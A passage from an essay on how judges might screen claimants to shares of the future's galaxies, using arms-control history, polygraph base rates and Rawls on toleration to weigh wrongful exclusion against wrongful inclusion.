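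Continued monitoring, on which safeguards depend, is therefore of little use once a claimant is out of reach. Tomasik suggests settling a mixture of factions in every galaxy so that they can watch each other, though one faction might eliminate the rest. These limits on monitoring strengthen the case for checking before acting. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first spacecraft leave. *The value of moral diversity* suggests that others could demand verifiable commitments from a would-be destroyer before letting it leave the solar system.

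The fact that a grant is irrevocable does not by itself call for a stricter standard, because exclusion may be irrevocable too. Nobody could compensate the Order once others had settled every galaxy. If permanence makes both errors a hundred times worse, the decision threshold stays the same, because it depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. Permanence does make it more valuable to wait for better evidence, provided that waiting does little harm and the evidence is likely to improve.

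Even perfect knowledge of the Order's present aims would go out of date. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in every thousand years that the harsher reading takes over. The chance that the gentle one survives for 100,000 years, roughly the time light needs to cross the Milky Way, is

0.99^100 = 37 per cent

Tomasik doubts that anyone could keep a learning mind's goals fixed for billions of years. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about promises and expect that superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts possible. If they are right, the Order's future aims would matter much less, but the judges would have to be sure of the contract before the Order left.

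### An aim is not an act

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid states from wanting nuclear weapons. This makes inspectors' work easier, but it also has a moral basis, since most people think it wrong to punish someone for a thought. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes people who merely want different things from those who violate others' boundaries by killing, stealing or enslaving, and he considers force much easier to justify against the violators.

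If every other claimant receives galaxies because of a general right to a share of the future, refusing the Order a share denies it something it was owed, even though its members have done nothing wrong. This is not quite punishment, since the Order would lose nothing it already has. Arms control offers almost no guidance on whether the refusal is fair. Its treaties regulate conduct rather than aims, and governments that acted on a judgement of aims, as in Iraq, usually said they were acting because of weapons.

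The judges could copy the treaties and forbid torture without judging anyone's views on it. This rule would be fairer, and it would work wherever they could still detect and stop torture. Far from Earth, the chance to prevent torture might pass before anyone commits it, which is why the judges would want to know about aims.

Even if the judges could read aims reliably, they would face hard cases. Ord points out that people who think it always wrong to lie or break a promise could make especially good partners in moral trade. A member of the Order might believe that the guilty deserve to suffer for ever, and still keep a promise never to make them suffer. If the judges excluded her for her beliefs, they would turn away someone who would never have hurt anyone, but if they admitted her, they would have to rely on her word, and her successors', in a place they could never visit.

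## What rules would limit both wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion?

Although the judges of the Order of Redress can't know what its members will want in a thousand years, they can choose what to test, who runs the test and how much to grant at once. The arms-control cases suggest that these choices affect how often judges make mistakes. The rules below are inferences from those cases. Nobody has tried them on value systems, and each has a serious weakness.

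### Test conduct before belief

Rousseau thought a state should not tolerate religions that teach that there is no salvation outside the church. He argued that people who believe their neighbours are damned must either convert or torment them, so nobody can trust them to keep the peace. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, replies that experience has not borne this out, and that a plausible psychological argument is not enough to justify denying anyone toleration. Rousseau's test would have falsely accused many believers of being a threat to peace.

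The judges should ask what claimants do with the minds and computers they already control, and should list the forbidden acts before they know who is applying. Otherwise, a claimant may be unable to satisfy them whatever it does, as happened to Iraq once the United States said that Saddam Hussein's intentions would never be peaceful.

Rules also work better when they limit things that outsiders can see. Coe and Vaynman found that the most successful arms-control effort between the world wars covered only the building of capital ships, the largest warships. Governments could count these through espionage, so nobody had to admit inspectors. But nothing so visible separates the Order's two readings of its founding text. To tell them apart, the judges would have to see what the Order's computers were running, which is at least as intrusive as the inspections Iraq resisted.

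Judges can also learn little from the conduct of a claimant that has never had the power to do what the rule forbids. They shouldn't ignore private writings or defectors, since a defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. They can use evidence of belief to decide where to look, and still require evidence of conduct before excluding anyone.

### Make it safe to tell the truth

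South Africa admitted to building nuclear bombs and soon regained its international standing, while Iraq came to expect punishment whether it confessed or not. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the general problem the "assurance dilemma": when a government makes its threats more believable, it makes its promise not to punish less believable. This may help explain why American threats have worked only 18 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the estimate.

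Pauly recommends three remedies. A government can separate its demands, so that meeting one of them ends part of the punishment. It can restrain allies who might punish the target anyway. It can also tell the target what the government already knows, so that a confession reveals nothing new.

The rules would have to make it better for the Order to admit to a cruel faction than to hide one. Suppose the judges detect 80 per cent of hidden factions and exclude every claimant they catch. If they also exclude claimants that confess, the Order does better to keep quiet, because it then has a 20 per cent chance of a full share. If they instead give a claimant that confesses a quarter of its share, under supervision, the Order does better to confess.

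This offer would appeal to leaders who want many things besides cruelty, or who would be glad to be rid of the faction. A supervised share would be worthless to fanatics, who want only what the supervisors forbid.

Telling claimants what the judges know also has a drawback, because claimants can then confess only what the judges already know, as Iraq did. The judges could describe their evidence in general terms, withhold some details, and see whether the confession includes them.

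### Ask only for proof that an honest claimant could have

Before making any demand, judges should ask how an innocent claimant would meet it. By 2002 Iraq could not produce records of weapons it had destroyed in secret, and Iran, even if honest, might now be unable to account for uranium scattered by bombing. Nobody could prove that the Order will never turn cruel, but the Order could keep a record of every mind it creates from now on and let inspectors sample that record.

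A deceiver could exploit this rule by destroying its records and then claiming it can't be expected to produce them. The judges can partly prevent this by announcing in advance which records they will want. They would then give little weight to gaps in the records from before the announcement and a lot to later ones.

The ceasefire terms gave Iraq such a warning, so its secret destruction of weapons was fair grounds for suspicion in 1991. But repeating the demand in 2002 could not restore the records, so Iraq's failure to meet it added almost nothing to what inspectors already knew.

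### Keep the judges from profiting

In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that evidence of a violation must strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, writes that many American allies had since come to distrust Washington's evidence, partly because Washington had failed in the 1980s to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that some allies probably found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

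The natural rule is that the judge should not be someone who gains by exclusion. In 2003, weapons inspectors had less stake in the answer than the governments that wanted Saddam gone, and their findings were more accurate. But when claimants are dividing everything among themselves, the others all gain if one is refused, so there may be no disinterested party to appoint.

It may be easier to remove the gain from exclusion. The judges could hold a refused share in reserve, so that the claimant could apply for it again and nobody else could use it in the meantime. This would work only if the reserve lasted, because other claimants who expected to divide it after a century would still profit from the exclusion.

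Disinterested judges may also be badly informed. The IAEA needed intelligence from its member states to find hidden plants. Similarly, the Order's closest rivals may know it best, so they could give evidence but should not vote on the verdict.

### A hundred claimants

In a hypothetical group of 100 claimants, ten are deceivers with cruel aims and the other 90 are sincere and harmless. A screen flags eight of the deceivers and nine of the sincere claimants. If the judges exclude all 17, more than half of the exclusions are wrongful. A stricter screen flags nine deceivers and 27 sincere claimants, so the judges catch one more deceiver by excluding 18 more harmless claimants.

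Suppose they return to the first screen, but exclude only those who also fail a second, independent test with 90 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms:

deceivers excluded: 8 × 0.9 = 7.2

sincere claimants excluded: 9 × 0.1 = 0.9

The second test spares about eight sincere claimants and lets in roughly one more deceiver. The judges could also give it to everyone flagged by the stricter screen:

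| Rule | Deceivers excluded | Sincere claimants excluded | Share of exclusions that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen alone | 8 | 9 | 53% |
| Stricter screen alone | 9 | 27 | 75% |
| First screen, then independent test | 7.2 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Stricter screen, then independent test | 8.1 | 2.7 | 25% |
| First screen, then a test that shares its assumption | 8 | 9 | 53% |

The stricter screen followed by the independent test catches slightly more deceivers than the first screen alone and wrongly excludes far fewer non-deceivers. The judges can use a strict first test if failing it leads only to a careful second one.

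The last row shows what happens when the tests are not independent. Suppose one test examines claimants' old writings and the other relies on interviews with former members. In both, the judges treat any talk of making the guilty suffer as a sign of wanting to torture them. The nine sincere claimants, who meant that the guilty should feel remorse, fail both tests, and so do the eight deceivers. The second test adds no information, so each excluded claimant is still 47 per cent likely to be a deceiver. If the judges believe the tests are independent, they will put that figure at 89 per cent.

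Even a partly shared assumption can greatly increase wrongful exclusions. If it caused three of the nine false alarms, those three claimants would fail again, along with, on average, about 0.6 of the other six. The judges would then exclude about 3.6 sincere claimants instead of 0.9.

Judges should therefore record which assumption each piece of evidence depends on, and check how much evidence would be left if that assumption were false. American analysts who had done this in 2002 might have noticed that their confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons rested partly on Curveball's stories about biological ones. The record would not have caught every error, because people can't write down an assumption they don't know they are making. Few analysts, for example, would have thought to write down the assumption that a state which had disarmed would be able to prove it.

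These results also depend on one claimant in ten being a deceiver. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees, even if it were more accurate than any test likely to be used in practice. If ten of 10,000 claimants were deceivers, the first screen and the independent test together would still exclude about 100 sincere claimants along with seven deceivers.

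### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the judges still need a default. They could exclude a claimant whenever they have doubts, or admit it unless someone shows that it is dangerous:

| | Exclude when in doubt | Admit unless danger is shown |
|---|---|---|
| Who must produce evidence | The claimant | The judges |
| Error assumed to be worse | Wrongful inclusion | Wrongful exclusion |
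| Decision assumed to be reversible | Exclusion, because the claimant can apply again | Inclusion, because others can step in later |
| When that assumption fails | Others have settled the refused galaxies | The claimant is out of reach |

Rawls makes the best-known case for inclusion when he discusses whether a just society should tolerate an intolerant religious sect. He grants that the sect has no right to complain if others suppress it, since it would do the same to them. But this doesn't entitle them to suppress it, because other citizens can object whenever someone loses an equal liberty without sufficient reason. He would let the tolerant restrict the sect only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

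Rawls can be this generous because he expects intolerance to fade. People whose liberties a just constitution protects tend to become loyal to it over time. He makes an exception for a sect that is so strong at the start, or grows so fast, that this process has no time to work. Whether to restrict such a sect, he writes, is a practical dilemma that "philosophy alone cannot resolve".

In *Militant Intolerant People*, Medina doubts that intolerance fades so reliably. A group that stays on the fringe may become more alienated and radical. In Weimar Germany, extremists of the left and right could speak freely and compete for power, and Medina thinks their struggle helped destroy the republic. But he notes that American democracy has survived its own militant groups without permanently giving up free speech.

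The Order seems to fall under Rawls's exception. Control of a tenth of the galaxies would immediately make it enormously strong, and its members would be leaving the society whose institutions were supposed to win them over. Its victims would be minds it had created, who might pose no danger to anyone else's security. But Rawls lets citizens force a sect to respect the liberty of others, which would protect simulated wrongdoers if they count as persons. His argument therefore supports admitting the Order to a shared society much more strongly than it supports sending it off alone.

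The case for excluding also faces a difficulty, because some doubt always remains. In the example, a claimant that passes the first screen still has about a 2 per cent chance of being a deceiver. Someone who thinks wrongful inclusion is 50 times as bad as wrongful exclusion would refuse any claimant whose chance of being a deceiver is above a threshold just below that, and so would refuse all 100. Some people would accept this, given how much suffering a single hell could contain, but they should admit that they oppose making any grants.

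Better tests can narrow the disagreement over whom to exclude. With only the first screen, a claimant that fails is 47 per cent likely to be a deceiver. A judge who considers the two errors equally bad would therefore exclude nobody, while one who considers wrongful inclusion twice as bad would exclude all 17 that fail. With the independent test added, claimants that fail the screen but pass the second test are 9 per cent likely to be deceivers, and those that fail both are 89 per cent likely. Any judge who considers wrongful inclusion between an eighth as bad and ten times as bad as wrongful exclusion would then exclude only the claimants that fail both.

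Postponing the verdict when judges can't decide can also do harm. The National Research Council recalls that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in practice suspended, some for years, and morale suffered badly. If the judges postpone a verdict on the Order, they should set a date for deciding and keep the Order's share intact until then.

### Who would enforce a finding?

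Iklé's main point was that detecting a violation is not enough. Even near-certain detection will not deter a government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response. He had made a similar argument for the RAND Corporation in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960).

He expected the response to be weak. World opinion would count for little because people soon forget, and the injured government might value other policies more than punishing a past violation. He also distinguished restoring the military balance from punishing the violator. If the injured side only restores what it had before the agreement, the violator loses almost nothing by cheating, an attitude he summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To punish the violator, the injured side must be ready to spend more on defence and risk an arms race.

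If the only penalty were having a galaxy taken back, the Order would be no worse off for trying. The judges could also require a deposit, perhaps part of the Order's share near Earth, which it would lose if it broke the rules. A deposit would deter leaders who valued those resources for other purposes, but not a fanatic who cared only about punishing the guilty.

Someone would also have to be willing to act. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's, because distant cheating did not put them at risk. Torture inside the Order's computers might not threaten any of its neighbours, so they would have to intervene for the victims' sake alone, perhaps at great expense. Before making any grant, the judges should therefore decide who must act on a finding and set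 aside the resources to do it.

Punishment carries a further danger that is only partly present in arms control. Forethought warns about threats between value systems, in which one party extorts another by threatening to do something the other considers terrible. The Order could threaten to torture every mind in its power if anyone tried to rescue them, and its enemies could make equally terrible threats in return. Forethought argues that, on many moral views, carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small fraction of all resources. A forfeited deposit is a better penalty because it transfers resources without creating new suffering.

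### The patient deceiver

A claimant with cruel aims might behave well until the checks end. Similarly, Medina says militant groups can accept a truce while they are too weak to impose their views.

The usual answer is to make grants gradual and revocable. The Order might begin with one star system near Earth, receive more as its record grew, and lose what it had if inspectors found torture. Early grants should be small, because a claimant may refuse further checks and keep what it has, as North Korea did in 1993 with whatever plutonium it had hidden.

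A good record clears some deceivers more convincingly than others. Suppose that five of the ten deceivers are impatient and have a 20 per cent chance of giving themselves away at each stage, while the other five never slip. After ten stages the number still undetected is

5 × 0.8^10 + 5 = 5.5

The checks have caught nearly all the impatient deceivers and none of the patient ones, so the judges would learn very little from an eleventh stage of the same kind. The National Research Council describes a similar problem with repeated polygraph tests. If the FBI had tested its agent Robert Hanssen three times during the 15 years he spied for Moscow, it probably would not have caught him before he had done considerable damage.

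Keeping the end date of the checks secret would help, because in von Stengel's inspection game, the state violates once it knows that the inspector has no visits left. But a claimant bound for a distant galaxy can work out for itself when it will be out of reach, so the judges can't hide that date from it.

Rules can also limit the damage a deceiver could do. In 2002 a commission led by John Hamre recommended that the US Department of Energy's laboratories use the polygraph less and make other changes that would make spying harder to do and easier to notice. The National Research Council approved, because such measures reduce the harm from spies that tests miss. For value systems, the equivalent might be Tomasik's proposal to have several factions settle in every galaxy, or a ban on any one claimant running large numbers of minds that nobody else can see.

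These rules would burden sincere claimants, who would live under permanent supervision and whose rivals would always have a reason to accuse them. Iraq's experience suggests that a party stops cooperating when it expects to lose everything whatever it does. Revoking a grant should therefore require at least as much evidence as refusing one, and the accusers should not receive what the claimant loses.

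Continued checks have an advantage over trying to read a claimant's aims at the start because they don't depend on whether it was lying. An Order that planned torture all along and one that turned cruel after ten thousand honest years would look the same until they acted, and the same inspectors could catch either. But if the Order's leaders can wait longer than anyone can watch them, the judges have to decide how much they are willing to put permanently beyond reach.
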